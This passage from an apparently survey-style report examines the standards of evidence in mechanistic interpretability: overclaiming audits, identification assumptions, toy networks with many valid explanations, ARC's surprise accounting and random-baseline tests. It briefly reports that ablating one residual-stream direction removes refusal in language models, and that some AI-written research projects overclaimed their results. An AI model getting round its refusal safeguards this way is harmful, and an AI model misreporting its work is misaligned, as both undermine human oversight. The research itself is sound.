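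But if no method reached the third rung, every claim with third-rung wording counted as a gap. By the same arithmetic, at least 86 of the 99 gaps must be of this kind. The headline figure therefore mostly measures how often researchers use words like "encodes", and they may not mean much by them. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "encodes" often just means that a probe can read the information. Their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, two rungs below where their coding rules put it. Hedging did not change a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 gaps that depended only on conventional verbs or the word "the", the rate fell to 47.0%.

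Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then repeated the classification. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had set a target of 0.6 in advance, and alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. All seven models chose the same rung for the wording in only 34% of cases.

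The headline share of claims with a gap depends heavily on which model codes them. It was 34% with DeepSeek V3 and 66% with Mistral Large. With Opus 4.5, the original coder, it was 42% when the model worked from a fixed prompt, without the tools and human oversight of the original session. The 95% confidence interval around the original figure runs from 44% to 63%, but it accounts only for which papers were sampled, so changing the coder can move the result outside it. "Between a third and two thirds" is probably as precise as the study allows. Even close agreement between the models would not have shown that the figure was right, because they were trained on overlapping text and may make the same mistakes.

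Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They thought one of their five example papers claimed more than its method allowed when it described its result as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, but several other groups have replicated that result.

### Validation and identification

Even when a method can support the kind of claim a paper makes, many other claims may fit the same evidence. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) distinguishes validating an explanation from identifying it. Validation shows that the explanation agrees with what happened in the experiment. Identification requires reasons to think that the result singles out this explanation, and those reasons always depend on assumptions.

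*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. In their data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could be detecting doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or men, which would not. Every sentence in the data fits both readings equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, and a million such sentences provide zero bits of evidence about which is right. One sentence about a female doctor could distinguish them.

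Lin and Liu list what the usual measurements leave open for four kinds of study:

| Study | Usual measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | Whether the effect passes through other, parallel pathways |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Change in behaviour when researchers turn the feature up | Whether a different dictionary would describe the activations equally well |
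| Causal abstraction, which matches activations to the steps of a simple algorithm | How well the two match under interventions | Whether the search for a match found a spurious one |
| Probing followed by ablation | Drop in performance | Whether a null result means that the information is absent or just spread out |

Passing such tests doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. Both looked credible until a third study found that each was partly right, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare. (Work on very small networks has since measured how many explanations can pass the same tests.)

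Lin and Liu audited ten papers to find out whether researchers state their assumptions. They deliberately picked well-known work from several branches of the field, and one person classified all of it. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately explaining why the score identified the cause, and three did so in part. The other two, both studies of how interpretability methods fail, kept validation and identification separate.

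Some of the audit's coding is debatable. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues' paper on the name-choosing circuit, one of the ten, never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, even though Wang and colleagues discovered one, the backup name movers. The audit also records no falsifiability test for that paper, although the experiment that repeated both names could easily have contradicted the proposed explanation.

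Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently, and again reported that none had a section on identification assumptions. However, the coders saw only the title, abstract and basic details such as the venue. An abstract doesn't show which sections a paper contains, so the coders would probably have recorded zero even if half the papers had one. This result therefore provides close to zero bits about the main text. The zero out of ten is more informative, because that coder searched the full papers. Still, if the ten had been a random sample, a zero would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having such a section, at the usual 95% confidence level. (This limit is calculated here, and a hand-picked sample doesn't strictly support even that.)

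The other main count depends on how disagreements between the two coders are resolved, and Lin and Liu resolved them both ways. Under the strict rule, 19 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification, and under the permissive rule, 26 did. The coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa on a similar scale to alpha, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Under the strict rule, all six SAE papers but only two of the seven patching papers made the substitution. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made its users more careful, which is plausible, though the comparison covers very few papers.

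Lin and Liu argue that a causal claim always needs assumptions, so researchers should number them, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. This argument doesn't depend on the counts above. Economists already follow a similar norm. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections listing assumptions could turn into boilerplate. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) follows the proposed norm. It examines the claim that a language model's explanation of its own answer draws on the cue that produced the answer, and it states what would support or falsify the claim before presenting any results.

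### From a causal effect to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers need several further steps to get from finding a causal effect to explaining a mechanism. The paper is an argument rather than an audit, and much of its evidence comes from neuroscience, where researchers faced the same problems earlier.

Neuroscientists face a problem similar to the one with probes. They can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Interventions help with this problem, but a component can matter without doing the job that researchers attribute to it. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, yet the birds recover if the region is permanently destroyed.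 The immediate effect came partly from the sudden disruption to other circuits, so it was poor evidence about what the region does. Ablating an attention head could mislead researchers in a similar way, since later components respond to the change.

Hu and colleagues' next step is to work out how the components depend on each other. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of a region in its motor cortex show preparatory activity. Each half might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time for the movement. The results suggest that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Researchers needed two interventions with different predictions to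 reach this conclusion, much as they needed more than one ablation to find the backup name movers.

Hu and colleagues add that the choice of what to study is itself a hypothesis. Someone who only ablates attention heads will get an explanation in terms of attention heads, whether or not the computation is organised that way. They recommend checking the levels above and below, then testing which parts of the explanation stay the same when the measurement, task or trained network changes. This is a way to look for explanations beyond the eight described earlier.

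Lee and colleagues judge whole families of methods by three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it remains true across runs and on new data, and predictive if researchers can use it to forecast how the model will behave.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
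| Attention (reading explanations from where a model attends) | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues assigned the grades by their own judgement and give no scoring procedure. Some grades are based on specific evidence, such as an SAE feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data but failed to carry over to ordinary web text. But each grade covers a whole family of methods, so it doesn't separate careful studies from careless ones. The table also has no row for ablation or patching, which most of the claims in Joshi and colleagues' sample rely on.

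### Why a rung is not a number of bits

A method's rung is a poor indicator of how much evidence a particular result provided. The ablation of feature 17,491 and the test that repeated both names were both interventions, but one gave much stronger evidence than the other. An audit that records only the rung would miss that difference. Changing "encodes" to the more cautious "correlates with" makes a claim more accurate but leaves the likelihood ratio the same.

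Joshi and colleagues, Lin and Liu, and Moshkovitz and colleagues did not record whether papers report how often a false explanation would produce the same result. They also did not run any code, so they had to assume the reported results were correct.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns a study's experiments and goes through a checklist, and tried it on 30 interpretability projects. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one problem with consistency or with following the stated goal. These rates are little evidence about published research, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and a project counted as failing a checklist item if it failed in any of three runs. The full agent agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, while versions that couldn't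 run the code agreed only about 45%, which shows that reading alone can miss problems.

Some of the problems directly affected the evidence. One AI-written project on the name-choosing task concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another, on how models handle unanswerable questions, claimed to have found an important circuit, but in its own results, ablating this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation, which is evidence against the claim.

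## Networks small enough to analyse completely

Lin and Liu objected that passing a test doesn't identify an explanation, which raises the question of how many other explanations would also pass. Nobody can count them in GPT-2 small, which has about $2^{1750}$ edge sets of size 200 alone. In a network with only a handful of neurons, though, a computer can test nearly every explanation of a given kind. Researchers have also used networks this small to calculate how many bits a complete explanation takes.

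### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logic functions. Their main example computes XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, with 18 connections in total. It gets every case right. Explaining how it does so means identifying which simpler logic gates (AND, OR and so on) it combines and which neurons act as those gates.

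Interpretability researchers usually either find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did, or start from a possible algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both. For the circuit-first search, they tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed every logic gate consistent with its activations. This gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

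In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues started with formulas for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that behave like the intermediate steps. They tested candidates with a form of activation patching. To test a neuron for the step "A or B", for example, they ran the network on the inputs 1 and 0, where this step is true, copied the neuron's activation, and inserted it into a run on 0 and 0. If the neuron carries "A or B", the output should change from 0 to 1. The four possible inputs give 16 such pairs of runs for each step, and the researchers accepted a match only if the network gave the predicted output every time. They tried two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

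If $N$ explanations pass every test and were equally plausible to begin with, choosing between them takes another $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For the 85 circuits, that is 6.4 bits. The 18 connections have $2^{18}$ possible subsets, so identifying one takes 18 bits, of which the accuracy test supplied at most 11.6. Choosing how to interpret the neurons takes about another 9 bits.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the exercise with other logic functions, other random seeds and hidden layers of two to five neurons. The bits in this table are calculated from their counts:

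| Search | Explanations that pass | Bits unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first, XOR example | 45,543 | 15.5 |
| Algorithm first, XOR example | 159 | 7.3 |
| Circuit first, median for layers of 2 neurons | 38 | 5.2 |
| Circuit first, median for layers of 5 neurons | 910,000 | 19.8 |
| Algorithm first, median for layers of 2 neurons | 8 | 3.0 |
| Algorithm first, median for layers of 5 neurons | 3,700 | 11.9 |

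Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had only one circuit with only one interpretation. The circuit-first counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network and only considered gates contained in a single neuron. Even some untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance had several perfect explanations.

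### How different are the survivors?

Some of the explanations differ much less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from a second XOR network. In several of them, one first-layer neuron is a NAND gate (true unless both inputs are 1) and another is a NOR gate (true only if both inputs are 0). A second-layer neuron then computes "NAND or NOR" in one reading and copies NAND in another. NAND is true whenever NOR is, so the second-layer neuron has the same value on every input under both readings.

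The 24 readings fall into six groups of four, where the readings in each group assign the same values to every neuron. (This grouping is a calculation from the published list.) Readings in the same group differ only in what a gate would do in situations that never come up, and this accounts for 2 of the 4.6 unresolved bits. A researcher could still find out what the gate does in one such situation by overwriting activations to force NOR on and NAND off, a combination the network never produces by itself.

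The other 2.6 bits come from the choice of threshold. The first neuron's activation is in a low band if both inputs are 1, a high band if both are 0, and a middle band otherwise. If we put the threshold below the middle band, the neuron is a NAND gate, and if we put it above, the neuron is a NOR gate. It would be more natural to say that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, but the search only allowed yes-or-no labels. I don't think more data would resolve the ambiguity, because it comes from that restriction on labels.

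The second network also carries "A or B" in two different neurons, so a formula that uses this step fits in two places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case of such redundancy. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Three circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B and excludes the only circuit that describes the whole network. Interventions on single nodes identify that circuit. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B outputs 0, which rules it out. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A.

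In a network this small, researchers can calculate how many bits each kind of recording provides. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks of four noisy units, one in which the units feed back into each other and one in which they form a one-way chain. Two steps after any input, both networks give each output with exactly the same probability, so an experiment that only sets the input and reads that output provides zero bits about which network it is, however many trials it includes. Recording one internal unit is expected to bring the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network in about 17 trials, and recording all four units is expected to do so in about four trials. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to 4.3 bits, so recording one unit provides about a quarter of a bit per trial and recording all four provides about one bit.

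### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of other explanations may not matter if the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control a network. All 45,543 explanations of the XOR network agree about its four outputs, so anyone who only cares about those outputs would learn nothing more by choosing between them. The developer who gains nothing from telling seven harmless explanations apart is in the same position.

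He and colleagues tested 223 claims of the kind "some set of at most three heads carries the answer", about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. One example is enough to prove such a claim, even if other sets also carry the answer. They confirmed 220 of the claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no smaller set would do takes many more interventions. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000.

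They also examined how models refuse harmful requests. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to confirm that, for more than 90% of such requests, removing a single direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing. The models refused between 65% and 91% of a set of 572 harmful requests before the removal, and none refused more than 1.4% after it. A developer worried about tampering can act on this result without knowing whether another direction would work equally well.

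The defence is weaker when the explanation has to hold in conditions nobody has tested. For the neuron that might detect either doctors or men, both readings give useful predictions until a female doctor appears. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour also needs to know about any backup components, like those for the name movers.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations will yield a unique one, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. They suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Even then, more than one explanation may remain. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. A reasonable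 compromise is to worry about competing explanations only if they disagree under some feasible intervention.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI alignment, judges explanations by a standard that doesn't require uniqueness. Jacob Hilton described it in 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The idea is to ask how surprising a behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and to charge the explanation for every coincidence it relies on:

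$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Hilton's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
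| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE output carries 1 bit of surprise, like a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so describing the OR gate takes 1 bit and lowers the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates alone saves about as many bits as it takes to describe. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

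Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. A different assumption would change the total, so surprise accounting depends on a choice of prior, as the earlier calculations did.

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If one in $2^k$ random candidates would do as well, selecting such a candidate takes $k$ bits of optimisation. An explanation counts as a full understanding if its total surprise is no higher than this amount, and more than one explanation could qualify.

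By this standard, the XOR networks hardly require a mechanistic explanation. Four right answers amount to 4 bits of surprise if each was equally likely to be right or wrong, and an explanation that assigns gates to five neurons will usually take more than 4 bits to specify. Hilton accepts a plain lookup table as a good enough explanation when no shorter one exists.

### Forty bits for ten parameters

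ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest member that ARC analyses in detail has 10 parameters, all weights. Its input is a list of two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one.

The network has two hidden neurons and reads the numbers one at a time. At each step, a neuron's new activation is a weighted sum of the latest number and both neurons' previous activations, with negative results replaced by zero. ARC also built an idealised version by hand, which is easier to follow. If its inputs are 3 and then 5, its neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first. After the second, one neuron holds 5 − 3 = 2, and the other would hold 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The output weights turn these activations into a score of 2 for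 the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing and makes about one mistake in 13,000. Write $x_0$ and $x_1$ for the two numbers. Because negative sums become zero, the difference between the two output scores follows a different formula in each of six regions of possible inputs, but it always has the form

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1, \qquad a_0, a_1 > 0.$$

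In four of the regions, the same number is always the larger one, and it is enough to know whether the coefficient $a_0$ or $a_1$ is bigger. The other two regions contain the cases where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal, and there the network is reliable only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are almost equal too.

| Step in the explanation | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons so that the input weights are 1 and −1 | 0 |
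| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients match to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in two regions | about 22 |
| Surprise left over | about 0 |

The rescaling adds no bits because it works for any weights and leaves the outputs unchanged. Each near-equality adds 11 bits because two unrelated coefficients would be that close only about one time in 2,048. The total is about 40 bits. The explanation also predicts a failure rate of one in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate, meaning one that researchers deduce from the weights instead of extrapolating from examples. Computing it took a handful of operations, while testing random inputs would have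 taken tens of thousands of samples to reach the same precision.

Nobody has measured how much optimisation went into this network, so ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly" matches it. The main reason to expect a match is that training probably had to make the two pairs of coefficients almost equal to reach such high accuracy, and these near-equalities account for more than half the total. If the match is right, roughly one in a trillion random settings of the weights would perform as well. The amount of optimisation cannot exceed the storage space of the weights, which is 320 bits if each takes 32 bits. The figure of 40 is approximate. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons gives an equally good network, so at least one of the 14 bits is arguably not a coincidence.

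### Why the method stalls at 432 parameters

The next network ARC describes has 32 parameters, finds the second-largest of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region one by one would already take too much computation to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate of the accuracy is about as efficient as random sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand the network fully, but are less sure than for the smaller one. They learned enough to build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

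They got stuck on a network with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Each neuron is either zero or active at each of ten steps, so there are up to $2^{160}$ patterns of activity, though most of them presumably never occur. An explanation that spends even 1 bit on each region would exceed the storage space of the weights after about 14,000 regions. (Both figures are calculated from the size of the network, again with 32 bits per weight.)

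ARC worked out what five of the trained network's 16 neurons do. Two keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous number, and the other holds how far the latest number exceeds it. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, which in two cases leaves out one particular earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and gets 99% accuracy. But it needs 22 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the remaining 11 have dense connections, and the small errors in the approximations add up.

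ARC set a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights, with an error no larger than random sampling would give for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match because ten thousand random lists are enough to measure an accuracy of 95.3% with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points.

Nobody appears to have met the challenge as of December 2026. The most detailed public attempts are in a comment thread that begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. The first commenter found a formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons' activations, based mainly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far. Another commenter found that almost every ablation badly damages the network's accuracy, and described its internal state as moving along a spiral whose angle encodes position. When somebody asked for a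 mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, that commenter replied with further analysis but no estimate.

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that predicts the average output of wide networks with random weights. At a width of 256 neurons and four hidden layers, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method starts by assuming that activations follow a simple bell-shaped distribution and then corrects for small deviations. Training can make the more complicated deviations important, so the method doesn't extend to trained networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve these estimates, also starts with random networks and calls the problem for trained ones "remarkably hard". A random network with hundreds of thousands of weights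 is easier to predict than a trained one with 432, because it has no learned structure to find, so the number of weights is not the main obstacle.

### Do these results apply to large models?

Méloux and colleagues caution that their toy networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size should show why. In their own experiments it got worse with size. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. The full network must have at least as many, because each of these circuits can be combined with the complete earlier layers. (This assumes that a circuit doesn't have to be sparse.)

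*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) supports this theoretically by proving that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible edge sets grows so quickly with a model's size that some very different sets must produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that a researcher would find any of them a sensible explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides more direct evidence, as it found alternative groups of neurons in real language models.

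A network that only has to get four cases right can be explained in many ways. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, then levelled off. A language model uses the same weights for a vast number of tasks, which might narrow the possible explanations further.

Different circuits may also amount to the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying an earlier token, using tokens that ranged from rare to common and five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits looked different for each frequency range. Yet edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99%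 of the circuits' performance. If that is typical, $\log_2 N$ overstates how much researchers really disagree about. It may not be, since Mahale found that differing circuits for the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small were not interchangeable.

A narrow enough question can have a unique answer even in a language model. He et al. studied five models that have the same design as GPT-2 small and differ only in their random seeds. They looked for the heads that carry the answer at the last word of a name-choosing prompt, and counted a set of heads as sufficient if replacing their outputs changed the answer at least 90% of the time. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was sufficient, so the experiment provided all 13.3 bits needed to identify it. GPT-2 small itself needs three heads, so a result from one model doesn't necessarily hold for another that behaves almost identically.

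The AlgZoo results are harder to dismiss as an artefact of network size. ARC argues that fully understanding such a small network is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large one, because language models can also easily find the second-largest of ten numbers. A full explanation of GPT-2 small would take about 500 million bits at 4 bits per weight, the rate for the 10-parameter network, while naming one circuit of 200 edges takes 1,750 bits. The rate could be very different for a large model, but a circuit diagram would still be a tiny part of a full explanation.

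However, few interpretability researchers need a full explanation, and failing to find one for 432 parameters is only weak evidence about whether a narrower claim about a large model is true. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) nevertheless hopes that full explanations are possible. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist even for the largest models. He gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the models, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

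## Comparing results with random baselines

In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues could count how many explanations pass a test. Nobody can do that in a language model, but researchers can estimate how often a method finds something when there is nothing to find. They do this by running the same analysis on a null model, which is a network or tool whose relevant structure they have destroyed or randomised.

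Researchers can run the same method on random networks to estimate the probability of the result if the hypothesis is false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a method reports a circuit in 80 of 100 random networks. The numerator, the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, can't exceed 1, so finding a circuit in the trained network gives at most 0.32 bits of evidence that training put one there. If the method had reported a circuit in only 1 of the 100 random networks, the limit would be 6.6 bits.

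### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest, using a threshold that pure noise passes about once in 1,000 tests. Sixteen voxels passed, some in a cluster inside the brain cavity. No voxels passed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

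If the voxels were independent, noise alone would produce about eight false positives, and the chance of at least one would be 99.97%. Finding an active voxel somewhere is therefore worth less than a thousandth of a bit, while the same result in one voxel chosen in advance could be worth up to 10 bits. (These figures are calculated here. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, and the researchers also required clusters of at least three, so the true chance of a false positive was different.)

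Standard software already included the correction in 2009, but many researchers didn't use it. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* used it, but only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference poster session did. *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, points out that people often cite the salmon study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, when its point was only that researchers should correct for multiple tests.

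### Finding structure in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any full analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. It collects examples from most of the field's methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly led to the answer, can still look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights. Probes read information from random networks with high accuracy. There is also a proof that causal abstraction methods can, in general, find algorithms in random networks.

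The paper includes a small example of its own, in which 300 film-review sentences were run through BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests is enough to remove this artefact. The harder cases are results that clearly beat chance but don't beat a random network. These can occur because a random network still receives the words. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations whatever the weights are, and a probe can learn the difference.

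The paper proposes a test for such cases:

1. Choose a family of null models, such as the same architecture with new random weights.
2. Choose a statistic $T$ for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
3. Run the whole method on the trained network and on $B$ null models, fitting a new explanation each time.
4. Count how many null models score at least as high as the trained network.

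The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level for any number of null models. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100. By this report's calculation, beating all 20 therefore gives at most 4.4 bits of evidence, and beating all 100 gives at most 6.7. The actual evidence could be much less, because a p-value doesn't depend on how often a real mechanism would score that high.

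The team tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 null models each:

| What the probe reads | Null model | Against guessing | Against the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | All weights random | Every layer is far better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | All weights random | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, in Pythia-160M | Random layers, trained embeddings | Far better | The final layers are clearly better |

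This probe's accuracy is very weak evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment during training, though BERT's lead over the random networks did tend to grow in later layers. The result also doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

The geography experiment uses a different baseline, which randomises the layers but keeps the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer). A probe on the embeddings alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lower that to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raise it slightly. Most of what the probe reads from the trained network was therefore already in the embeddings. But the embeddings are also a product of training, so a test of whether the model learned any geography at all would need to randomise them too.

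### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomised the labels and left the network unchanged. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe can only get these labels right by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

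A linear probe on activations from ELMo, another early language model, labelled 97.2% of words correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer labelled 97.3% correctly. On the control task, the linear probe got 71.2% and the probe with a hidden layer got 92.8%. The probe with a hidden layer could have learned almost any labelling, so its high accuracy on real grammar is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

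Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. The results for the linear probe were:

| Activations from | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer adds only 0.3 points over the untrained layer, less than the first layer adds, but it has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the other two layers, so probes there can rely more on memorised words.

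Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which is unlike real grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although an earlier test in the same paper had found the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random labelling, since they identify the word, which is all the control task requires.

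Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard baseline, and newer versions test for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can use position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they detected more than position.

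### Random models and partly random SAEs

People can often describe the features that SAEs produce, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the features are real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to identify where else the feature was active. In the largest model, scores on this task overlapped for the trained and random versions. The gap was wider in the smaller models.

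Even a random network preserves information about which token it received, so a feature for a single word is real and easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues destroyed this information by giving each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores dropped to about chance. They also found that trained and random models differ in how many different tokens activate a feature, a difference the usual score didn't capture. This number increased in later layers of trained models, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

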